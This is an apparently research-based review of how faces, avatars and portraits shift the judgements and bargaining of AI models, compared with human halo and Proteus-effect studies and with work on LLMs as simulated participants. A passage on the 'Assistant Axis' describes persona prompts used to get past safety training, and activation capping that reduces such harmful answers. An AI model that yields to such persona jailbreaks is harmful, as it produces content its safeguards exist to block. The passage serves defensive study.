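The filter produced a significant halo effect on 28 of the 33 trait questions for Qwen2, 33 for Pixtral and 32 for LLaVA 1.5. The other four models had between 28 and 31. Across all seven models, 92.6% of the tests were significant (the paper's abstract gives 94.8%). Only four of the significant differences favoured the unfiltered faces.

These counts measure how widespread the effect is, but not how large. For example, Qwen2 chose "accepting" over "racist" at a rate of 0.98 for the original faces and 0.99 for the filtered ones, and that difference counts as a highly significant halo effect. The table gives the rates for seven of the questions, with the original face first.

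| Positive and negative trait | Qwen2 | Pixtral | LLaVA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, insecure | 0.40 → 0.69 | 0.42 → 0.82 | 0.39 → 0.84 |
| Outgoing, shy | 0.30 → 0.49 | 0.05 → 0.35 | 0.13 → 0.30 |
| Artistic, boring | 0.07 → 0.34 | 0.38 → 0.67 | 0.41 → 0.55 |
| Trustworthy, untrustworthy | 0.64 → 0.78 | 0.67 → 0.87 | 0.76 → 0.93 |
| Focused, cheating | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.79 → 0.88 |
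| Obedient, unruly | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.77 → 0.81 | 0.31 → 0.30 |
| Peaceful, controversial | 0.82 → 0.79 | 0.64 → 0.76 | 0.49 → 0.59 |

Some of the changes are large. For Qwen2's choice between "confident" and "insecure", the filter explains about a third of the variance in the ranks (H = 302.9). Across all 33 questions, the filter raised Qwen2's rate of positive answers by an average of 13 percentage points.

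The lack of change for "focused" is not very informative, because the alternative was "cheating". Qwen2 almost never chose that, with or without the filter. The rate for "focused" was already 0.99 without the filter, so a more attractive face could hardly raise it. "Obedient" is a better example of a trait that looks didn't affect, because Qwen2's rate could have risen or fallen substantially.

The pattern partly resembles the one found in people. Judgments of confidence changed a lot, while the choice of "honest" over "sleazy" changed by only one or two points for Qwen2, Molmo and DeepSeek. But all seven models also judged filtered faces more trustworthy, which fits poorly with the near-zero effect for integrity in the 1991 meta-analysis. The effect sizes are hard to compare because people usually rate traits on a scale, while these models had to choose one of two words.

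The filter affected judgements of women more than judgements of men in all seven models. The person's sex also had an effect of its own. When models chose between a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female job, such as doctor and nurse, their answers differed significantly between photographs of men and women in 93.2% of cases, always in line with the stereotype. Models were also less likely to call people "immigrant" or "foreign" if they were White.

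Gulati and colleagues suggest that attractiveness may matter about as much as demographic traits. Across all 91 questions, the filter had a significant effect in 83.8% of tests, compared with 76.5% for gender, 69.2% for age and 62.3% for race. These percentages don't establish a ranking, because the researchers could test age on only 324 of the images and race on only 600, so those tests were more likely to miss small differences.

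The experiment did not include commercial models because the licences prohibited sending the photographs to such services, and because GPT-4 often declined to answer questions about a single face.

### Finding the face that fits a label

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, avoided the licensing problem by generating faces. They gave a model a trait and let its choices lead to a face, instead of showing it a face and asking for a trait. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL 235B, and the traits included "attractive", "criminal", "intelligent" and "trustworthy".

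An image generator drew the faces in the style of identity photographs. Ten sliders, each running from 0 to 1, controlled their features, including smiling, glasses, facial hair and skin colour. Each run started from some combination of slider positions. The program then moved one slider to a new random position, and the generator drew the face before and after the change. The model received both images in random order with a question such as "Which face better matches this adjective: criminal?" The program kept whichever face the model chose and moved on to the next slider. It tried a new position for each slider once every ten comparisons, and a full run had 2,000 comparisons. The researchers made ten runs for each label and model.

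This procedure does more than search for a single best face. Suppose every face z has a hidden score ℓ(z) for how well it fits the label, and the model picks the new face z′ over the current face z with probability

P(z′) = e^ℓ(z′) / (e^ℓ(z) + e^ℓ(z′)).

A long run then visits each face in proportion to e^ℓ(z). If the model chooses one face over another 75% of the time, the run visits that face three times as often as the other. The program discards the early part of the run, which still depends on the starting face. The rest is a sample of the faces that fit the label, according to the model's choices. Cognitive scientists developed the technique to study how people picture categories.

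The researchers summarized each slider by its median position in the sample. A median of 0.5 means no preference. The table lists some of the other medians.

| Label and slider | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent: eyeglasses | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Fun: smiling | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Attractive: East Asian | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
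| Criminal: feminine | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Criminal: masculine, receding hairline | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Criminal: dark or brown skin | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Trustworthy: eyeglasses | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

All four models associated glasses with intelligence and smiling with fun. They also had some more troubling associations in common. The "East Asian" slider was below the midpoint in every model for "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking", and the "feminine" slider was below it for "criminal". The models differed on other features, and on whether glasses make a face look more or less trustworthy. For faces in general, the typical rank correlation between two models' slider positions ranged from 0.30 to 0.56 depending on the pair.

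### How wide the intervals are

Most of these preferences are loose. The paper gives the range that contains the middle half of the sampled positions, which would be 0.25 to 0.75 if a slider made no difference. For "criminal" and the masculine slider, the range is 0.31 to 0.75 for Claude and 0.33 to 0.79 for GPT-5.4, so both accepted nearly the whole range of faces. Gemini's range, 0.47 to 0.93, shows a clearer preference. Claude's range for glasses on an intelligent face is much narrower, from 0.71 to 0.94.

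A wide range mainly reflects the variety of faces a model accepts, but some of the medians are also uncertain. If a run is long enough, its starting face should no longer matter and separate runs should agree. A standard check, R̂, compares variation between runs with variation within them and should be close to 1. It exceeded 1.1 for 49% of GPT-5.4's face sliders, 62% of Claude's, 81% of Qwen's and 90% of Gemini's. Gemini, whose runs agreed least, also produced the most extreme medians.

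The sliders' names may also be imprecise. Software found the sliders and picked a label for each from a list of candidates. For the "East Asian" slider, the runners-up included bloodshot eyes and freckled skin, and for "eyeglasses" they included several kinds of beard. A model that moves the "East Asian" slider down for "attractive" may partly be selecting against bloodshot eyes. The sliders also failed to produce faces recognisable as elderly, so the results can't show what the models associate with old age.

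Cherep and colleagues did not test for a halo effect, but their medians can be used for a rough check. If models associated attractiveness with goodness, the face they sampled for "attractive" should resemble the one for "trustworthy" and differ from the one for "criminal". Averaged over the four models, the ten slider medians for "attractive" correlate at about 0.47 with those for "trustworthy" and −0.22 with those for "criminal". Both correlations have the expected sign, but ten sliders are too few to rule out chance. Glasses don't fit the pattern, since every model associated them with looking more intelligent but less attractive, which suggests that stereotypes about particular features can work against a general halo effect.

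### Written profiles and gender

In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) gave models written profiles that described how people behave. "Attractive" in this study means likeable, and the profiles did not vary anyone's looks.

Fourteen models rated profiles of six employees of an AI startup on a seven-point scale. Two employees were warm and considerate, two had both strengths and faults, and two were difficult, with traits such as entitlement or aggression. The models also rated a second version of each profile with the gender changed, so that Dominic Reyes became Dominique Reyes and "he" became "she". In the changed versions, the warm pair scored 6.23 on average, the mixed pair 4.18 and the difficult pair 2.22. Changing the gender had no detectable effect on the ratings, which averaged 4.22 for the original profiles and 4.21 for the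 changed ones (p = 0.876).

However, this comparison could not have detected a general preference for men or women, because the original and changed sets each had equal numbers of both. If every model had rated every woman half a point higher, each set's average would have risen by a quarter of a point and the difference between them would still have been zero.

A smaller test in the same paper provides better evidence. The models rated one mixed profile, Alex Wilson, three times with only the pronouns changed. The average was 5.39 with "he", 5.28 with "she" and 5.32 with "they", and the differences were not significant (p = 0.238). The reported statistics suggest that the true gap between "he" and "she" is unlikely to be more than about a quarter of a point. That is small compared with the four-point gap between the likeable and the difficult employees, but the test used only one profile.

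When 198 people rated the same six employees, they ranked them in nearly the same order as the models did. The models' ratings were more extreme, about half a point higher than people's for the likeable employees and about half a point lower for the difficult ones.

One set of experiments varied faces and the other varied names and pronouns, so together they can't establish that looks affect a model's responses only when the prompt doesn't describe how the person behaves. The profiles were also written to differ sharply in likeability, which left little room for other cues to affect the results. Attaching the filtered and unfiltered photographs to the same written profiles would be a direct test.

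### Recognising, applying and enacting a stereotype

A model recognises a stereotype if it can identify what people associate with a certain look. It applies the stereotype if the look affects how it judges or treats a particular person, and enacts it if it behaves in the stereotyped way when a prompt gives it that look.

A model could know which stereotypes people hold about looks without using them to judge anyone. A survey could check the answer to "Which of these faces would most people call criminal?", and a model that gets it right could help someone who studies prejudice. The same model could ignore a defendant's looks when deciding on bail, as it should. A user may also want a model to enact a stereotype, as when a novelist asks for dialogue by a vain and handsome character.

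Cherep and colleagues asked which face "better matches" an adjective, which could be read as a question about common associations or about the two people shown. Their results are therefore good evidence that models recognize these associations, but leave open whether a model would treat the people differently, which the researchers acknowledge they did not test. Gulati and colleagues came closer to testing whether models apply the associations, because they asked for a "best estimate" about the person in the picture. But a model that must answer from a face alone may repeat the common stereotype as its best guess. It might still disregard the same face in an application that listed the person's qualifications.

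Research on people also separates these questions. *Maxims or Myths of Beauty?* (Langlois, Kalakanis and colleagues, 2000) reports separate meta-analyses of how people judge attractive individuals, how they treat them, and how attractive individuals behave. All three showed an advantage for attractive people, and the first two did so even among people who knew each other. In one theory the paper considers, expectations about attractive people lead to better treatment, and years of better treatment change how they behave. A model with an attractive portrait in its prompt has not had those years of better treatment, so bias in its judgements of others does not imply that it would act differently with an attractive face of its own. Claude 3 Haiku showed the reverse pattern in the bargaining game, where it kept more money when it had a fierce portrait of its own but barely reacted to its opponent's.

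## Whether the human findings can be carried over to models

Students with tall avatars bargained harder than students with short ones, so one might expect a language model with an imposing portrait to bargain harder too. More generally, the inference is that a model with a certain avatar will behave as people with that avatar do. Sun and colleagues reasoned this way when they predicted that fierce portraits would lead to less fair proposals, and described their result as consistent with research on people.

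A human finding can carry over to models in direction, size or cause. The direction carries over if a cue shifts the model's behaviour the same way as it shifts people's, and the size does if the shift is also about as large. The cause carries over if the same process produces both shifts, in which case an explanation of the Proteus effect also explains the model's behaviour. A game designer who wants a model to haggle in character as an ogre needs only the direction to carry over. A psychologist who uses simulated students to decide how many real ones to recruit needs the size, and one who hopes to test theories of the Proteus effect on models needs the cause. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) criticizes research that treats repeating a human experiment on a model as a direct transfer, and suggests thinking of it as a translation between different kinds of subjects.

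### What models learn from human writing

The argument for transfer starts with language models learning from human writing, in which villains often wear black and heroes are often tall. A model that has learned these associations can infer roughly the same traits from an avatar as a person would. The fantasy portraits support this step, because the models' ratings of aggressiveness agreed with the students' about as well as another student's would have.

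The other step is from the trait to the behaviour. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe it as role-play. A model that has only learned to predict text continues a prompt as similar text would probably continue. If the prompt describes a character, the most likely continuation is what people would expect such a character to say. The novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews in the training data contain many characters and plots. For example, a conversation that resembles a love triangle can lead a chatbot to play the rejected lover. On this account, a fierce portrait leads to high demands because fierce characters usually make them. The model doesn't need wishes of its own, and Shanahan and colleagues argue that it has none.

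However, Yee and Bailenson's students were still themselves and only looked tall for a few minutes, whereas Sun and colleagues told their models "You are the character". The role-play account therefore predicts that the models will imitate a black knight, not a student with a black knight for an avatar. A prompt closer to the human experiment would describe a student who puts on a headset and sees an unfamiliar body in the mirror. The two prompts could easily produce different results, because a knight lacks the manners that would restrain a student. The meta-analysts who combined 46 avatar experiments made a similar distinction when they excluded a study in which participants wrote about their avatar, because it showed how people saw the avatar and not whether it had changed them.

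Shanahan and colleagues also argue that a model doesn't settle on one character at the start. They compare it to a player in a game of 20 questions who never chooses an object and only makes sure that each answer fits the earlier ones. If the user asks what the object is and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. Similarly, a portrait of an ogre fits both a greedy ogre who takes $25 and a proud one who refuses it. When researchers average the results of many games that use the same portrait, they may be averaging over several characters, whereas a human participant remains one person throughout.

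### Directions inside the network

Shanahan and colleagues were describing models before the further training that gives a chatbot its usual helpful manner. More recent research has looked inside trained chatbots to see what changes when they take on a role. At each layer of the network, a long list of numbers called activations represents each token. These lists can be treated as points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers have found that some directions in that space correspond to character traits. They call such a direction a persona vector. To find one, they collect answers in which the model shows a trait and answers in which it doesn't, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. They can then steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction while it writes:

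h′ = h + αv,

where h is the original activation, v is the direction and α sets the strength. If the trait becomes more pronounced as α rises, the direction affects behaviour and is more than a by-product of it.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied a similar method to 275 roles, from consultant and lawyer to ghost and leviathan. They wrote five prompts for each role and asked 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They used another model to pick out the answers that were in character, then averaged the activations over those answers. They did this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

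In all three models, the roles differed most along one dimension. Reviewers and consultants were at one end and bards and ghosts at the other, and the order of the roles was very similar in any two models (correlations above 0.92). The default assistant was close to the end with the consultants. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "Assistant Axis",

v = (average for the default assistant) − (average for all roles).

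Steering changed how completely the models took on a role. Without steering, Qwen named its developer when asked about its origins, even though the prompt cast it as an economist. Steered away from the assistant, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to get around their safety training. In Qwen and Llama, preventing activations from falling below a threshold on the axis cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on ability tests.

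These results strengthen the case for carrying the human findings over to models, because they show that a role can affect a model through a general internal change, which could influence many kinds of behaviour. The change also seems to draw on human writing. When Lu and colleagues ran the same answers through the version of Gemma that had not yet been trained as a chatbot, they found nearly the same main dimensions. Steering two such versions towards the assistant made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants, and less often as having a religious purpose.

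But all the roles were given as text, and the three models don't accept pictures. To connect this work to avatars, researchers would need to show that a fierce portrait shifts a model's activations along a direction for aggression, and that cancelling the shift removes the higher demands. It is also unclear how long the internal change lasts. In long conversations, the content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next answer fell on the axis. Earlier turns may still matter, since users' messages depend partly on them. But a model's persona seems to depend heavily on what the user has just written, which makes it a poor match for a self-image that a person carries from one situation to the next.

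### What a model lacks

The most obvious argument against applying the human findings to models is that a model has no body. Yee and Bailenson's students saw an avatar that moved when they moved. In their 2009 experiment, an attractive avatar affected people who used it in front of a virtual mirror but not people who watched a recording of it. A model receives a still picture and a sentence, so it is more like the people who watched the recording. If models responded to avatars for the same reasons as people, the picture should have had little effect. But it clearly affected the bargaining, so models probably respond for different reasons.

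A student also comes to an experiment with a self-image formed over years of being a certain height and more or less assertive, and an avatar can only modify it. The nearest thing in a model is the default assistant persona, which a one-line prompt can largely replace. This is a reason to doubt that an effect will be the same size in models, even if it goes in the same direction.

The studies also differ in what they told their subjects. Yee and Bailenson hid the purpose of their experiments, while Sun and colleagues told the models to consider their character's traits. Saponara and colleagues told each model either that it was a participant in an experiment or that it was an expert predicting participants' choices. When the prompts contained no profile of a player's preferences, play differed more between models than between these two prompts. This could suggest that hiding the purpose matters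 less with models, but neither prompt indicated the expected effect, whereas an instruction to act out a portrait more or less does.

Finally, the experiment may be in the model's training data. The 2007 paper and many articles about it appeared long before developers trained current models, so a model with a tall avatar might bargain harder because it has learned that people in such studies do. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that even a perfect match on scenarios from the training data would overstate how well a model will do with new ones. They cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with human subjects, only one of which had tested the models on new scenarios.

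Memory of the 2007 paper is a poor explanation for the results with fierce portraits. Sun and colleagues varied a different feature, and their models accepted unfair offers more readily when their own portraits were fiercer, a result nobody would predict from the paper. Lab coats would make a better test of contamination. If simulated participants made fewer Stroop errors in a lab coat, they would be reproducing the finding in Adam and Galinsky's famous article, not that of the later replication, which found no benefit.

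### The human explanations, step by step

The self-perception explanation for the Proteus effect seems to depend more than the others on having a self. A model can infer traits from a picture, but it infers them about a character that the prompt has just introduced. People judge themselves from the outside when their inner feelings are unclear, and models have no known counterpart to those feelings. Bem's original theory, in which people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, fits models somewhat better than the version about avatars. A model's earlier replies are part of its input, and Shanahan and colleagues point out that a conversation can extend or overwrite the role in the opening prompt. This may partly explain why the bargaining models accepted unfair offers after making high demands themselves.

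Priming requires only that a cue activates related ideas and that those ideas influence action. Both steps have a rough counterpart in a model, since every token in the prompt can change the probabilities of later tokens. Ong's experiment with unexplained pictures is the closest to a priming study, and most of the models defected more often after seeing aggressive pictures. One difference is that priming fades in people, while the picture stays in the prompt.

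Priming alone can't explain how GPT-4o reacted to the two portraits, its own and its opponent's. GPT-4o demanded less when its opponent looked fierce, but if a fierce face just brought aggression to mind, it should have raised GPT-4o's demands no matter whose face it was. GPT-4o must have distinguished between the two characters, which fits role-play much better. Simple priming also doesn't explain why Claude 3 Haiku responded to its own portrait and almost ignored its opponent's.

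According to schema activation theory, using an avatar links people's ideas about themselves to their ideas about the avatar. The models that Lu and colleagues tested sometimes combined their usual identity with a role in a similar way. A model prompted to be a lawyer, for instance, might answer that it was a language model that could help with legal questions. The theory predicts that an avatar affects users more when they feel closer to it. Researchers could test a version of this prediction in models by steering a model further into its character and checking whether the character's portrait then influences the model's offers more. But the evidence for the prediction in people is mixed, so a clear result in models would not show that the two effects share a cause.

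Models can show effects like those of deindividuation, in which people lose sight of their own standards, though perhaps not through the same process. Lu and colleagues asked a model to play a role and answer a harmless question, then made a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often the model complied (r = 0.39 to 0.52). Keeping the activations close to the assistant's usual range reduced harmful answers, much as reminding people of their real identity might weaken an avatar's influence. But anonymity and crowds, which encourage deindividuation in people, have no obvious equivalent in models. The content of the role also mattered. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers, which looks more like playing a part than losing sight of one's standards.

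The account that Martin Coesel and colleagues prefer also relies on people feeling that they own the avatar's body and feeling uncomfortable when they act out of character with it. A model may act consistently with a portrait, but the role-play account predicts this without any discomfort. The steps with the clearest counterparts in models are therefore recognising a stereotype and producing behaviour that fits it, while the steps that involve a body or an established self-image have weak counterparts or none.

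### Large replications of human experiments

Few researchers have repeated avatar experiments with models, but many have repeated other psychology experiments. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 published psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects (the overall effects of a single factor). In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024), simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) from media research.

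Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) got weaker results with a newer benchmark, described in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*. They ran ten models through 12 well-known studies whose findings later research had supported. Where people had shown an effect, the models showed no effect or the opposite one 50% of the time. When the direction was right, 54% of the effects were less than half or more than twice as large as in people, and overestimates were more common than underestimates. About a quarter of the effects (0.50 × 0.46 = 0.23) therefore had both the right direction and roughly the right size.

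The type of experiment probably explains part of the gap. Cui and colleagues used experiments based on written scenarios, which suit a language model. Liu and colleagues included economic games, on which some models did especially badly. They scored agreement with the human conclusions from 0 to 1, and Claude Haiku 4.5, when told to act as a human participant, scored 0.62 on social psychology and 0.26 on games. The ultimatum game is an economic game, so the higher replication rates may overstate how well the human findings carry over to bargaining with an avatar.

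Contamination can make a model look more human than it is, but a model can also fail to reproduce a finding that its training data almost certainly describe. One of the 12 studies was Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 experiment on framing, among the most famous in psychology. People preferred a sure outcome when the wording emphasised lives saved and a gamble when it emphasised deaths. The models often chose the sure outcome with both wordings.

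Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that telling a model to play a person does not reliably make it behave like one. Compared with a plain prompt, an instruction to act as a human participant noticeably raised agreement with human results for 15 of 45 hypotheses and noticeably lowered it for another 15. Adding details such as age and occupation raised the average score by 0.034. Adding a life story to those details barely changed the average, because it helped with some hypotheses and hurt with others.

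The models that Cui and colleagues tested also produced a significant effect 68% to 83% of the time when the original experiment had found none. Some of these effects may be real but too small for the human study to detect, since the models' answers contained less random variation. The rate is still a reason for caution in avatar research. An athletic avatar did not change cyclists' heart rates, and an overweight avatar did not make shoppers choose less healthy food. A model that relied on stereotypes would probably predict an effect in both cases.

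### Models as forecasters

Defenders of simulation can reply that models predict the average results of experiments very well. In Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues' *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), GPT-4 simulated the answers of representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments with 469 effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, gives a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain all of it.

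This is good evidence that models can predict a lot about how people respond, probably including some effects of appearance. GPT-4 might well predict that a tall avatar makes people bargain harder. But predicting the Proteus effect in people is different from showing it. A model could predict the effect correctly even if its own portrait doesn't affect how it plays, or it could play as its portrait suggests and still be wrong about people.

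The forecasts are also less reliable for behavior than for survey answers, and the best-known avatar experiments measure behavior, such as how close people stand to someone or how they split money. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small models predict how 59,508 people in 62 countries would respond to messages about climate change. The models' errors were much larger for actions than for beliefs or support for policies.

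One reason may be that models overestimate how closely people's actions follow their attitudes. Among the human participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and action was 0.11. In GPT-4o mini's predictions it was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the prompt asked the model to reason from a theory about values and norms. A model could make the same mistake with avatars by predicting that a person who feels more confident will also demand more money, although the two are often only weakly related.

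Li and Ji also found that language models can give realistic answers but misestimate the effects of messages. The language models predicted individual answers nearly as well as statistical models fitted to human data, with average errors of 24 to 26 points out of 100 compared with 23 to 24. But their errors in estimating the messages' effects were about twice as large as the statistical models' errors, at around 9 points compared with 4.

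Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. An effect is a difference between two groups, so if the model's errors differ between the groups, the estimated effect is wrong by

(average error in group 1) − (average error in group 2).

In the 2007 experiment, students with tall avatars proposed keeping an average of $60.63 and students with short avatars $52.06, a difference of $8.57. If a simulation produced averages of $63 and $50, both would be within $2.50 of the human figures, but the difference would be $13, about 50% too large. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a model's labels were 90% accurate but still biased an estimated effect by roughly 30%.

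Appearance adds a further difficulty because it often involves race, gender or weight. Cui and colleagues found that models reproduced fewer results on socially sensitive topics, and Hullman and colleagues report that the share fell from 77% to 42%. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), a system predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy but did worse on those involving ethnicity or social norms.

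Models may do worse on these topics because they describe groups as outsiders see them. Hullman and colleagues discuss a study in which models answered questions as members of particular groups, and the answers were often closer to what outsiders expected of a group than to what its members said. This would be a serious problem for avatar experiments in which people act against a stereotype, such as those in which white participants showed less racial bias after using Black avatars.

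### Direction, size and cause

The direction of a human finding is a reasonable first guess about a model if the look has a clear stereotype and the prompt assigns that look to the model. Both models demanded more money with fiercer portraits, as that guess would predict. The guess is less reliable when the stereotype suggests no particular action. For example, human results with tall and short avatars didn't help predict whether an ogre would accept a bad offer. The guess is also unreliable when people don't follow the stereotype. General replications succeed between half and four fifths of the time, so researchers need to test each new combination of cue and model.

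There is little basis for carrying over the size. Cui and colleagues compared effect sizes on the Fisher scale, which stretches large correlations:

Z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

The models' values were two to three times those of people. The average correlation in human avatar experiments is 0.24, so similar inflation would produce correlations of about 0.45 to 0.63. The correlations in the bargaining game were close to that range, at 0.66 for GPT-4o and 0.54 for Haiku, but averaging over 20 proposals per portrait strengthened them. In dollars, the difference between GPT-4o's demands for the mildest and fiercest portraits was smaller than the effect of height on students' demands, and Haiku's was only slightly larger. Whether the models reacted more strongly than people therefore depends on whether the reaction is measured in correlations or dollars.

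The claim about cause has the least support. To identify a cause, researchers usually have to show that an effect appears under one condition and disappears under another. Yee and Bailenson did this with the mirror and the recording, and Adam and Galinsky did it by comparing people who wore a lab coat with people who only saw one. Results of this kind are interactions, and models reproduce them less often than main effects. Models reproduced 46% to 63% of interactions in the experiments by Cui and colleagues and 27% in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas*, though the second figure comes from only 22 tests. A model could match the main result of an avatar experiment but miss the comparison that explains it.

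*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues that models can simulate human participants but cannot replace them. Whether a model given a fierce-looking portrait makes high demands or ignores the portrait, its behavior neither confirms nor refutes a theory of the Proteus effect in people. Studying the effect in models requires separate experiments, such as showing a model the same portrait as its own face, its opponent's face, or an unrelated picture. Priming predicts a similar change in all three cases, while role-play predicts that the change depends on whose face it is. Sun and colleagues tested the first two cases and Ong the third, but they used different games and pictures.
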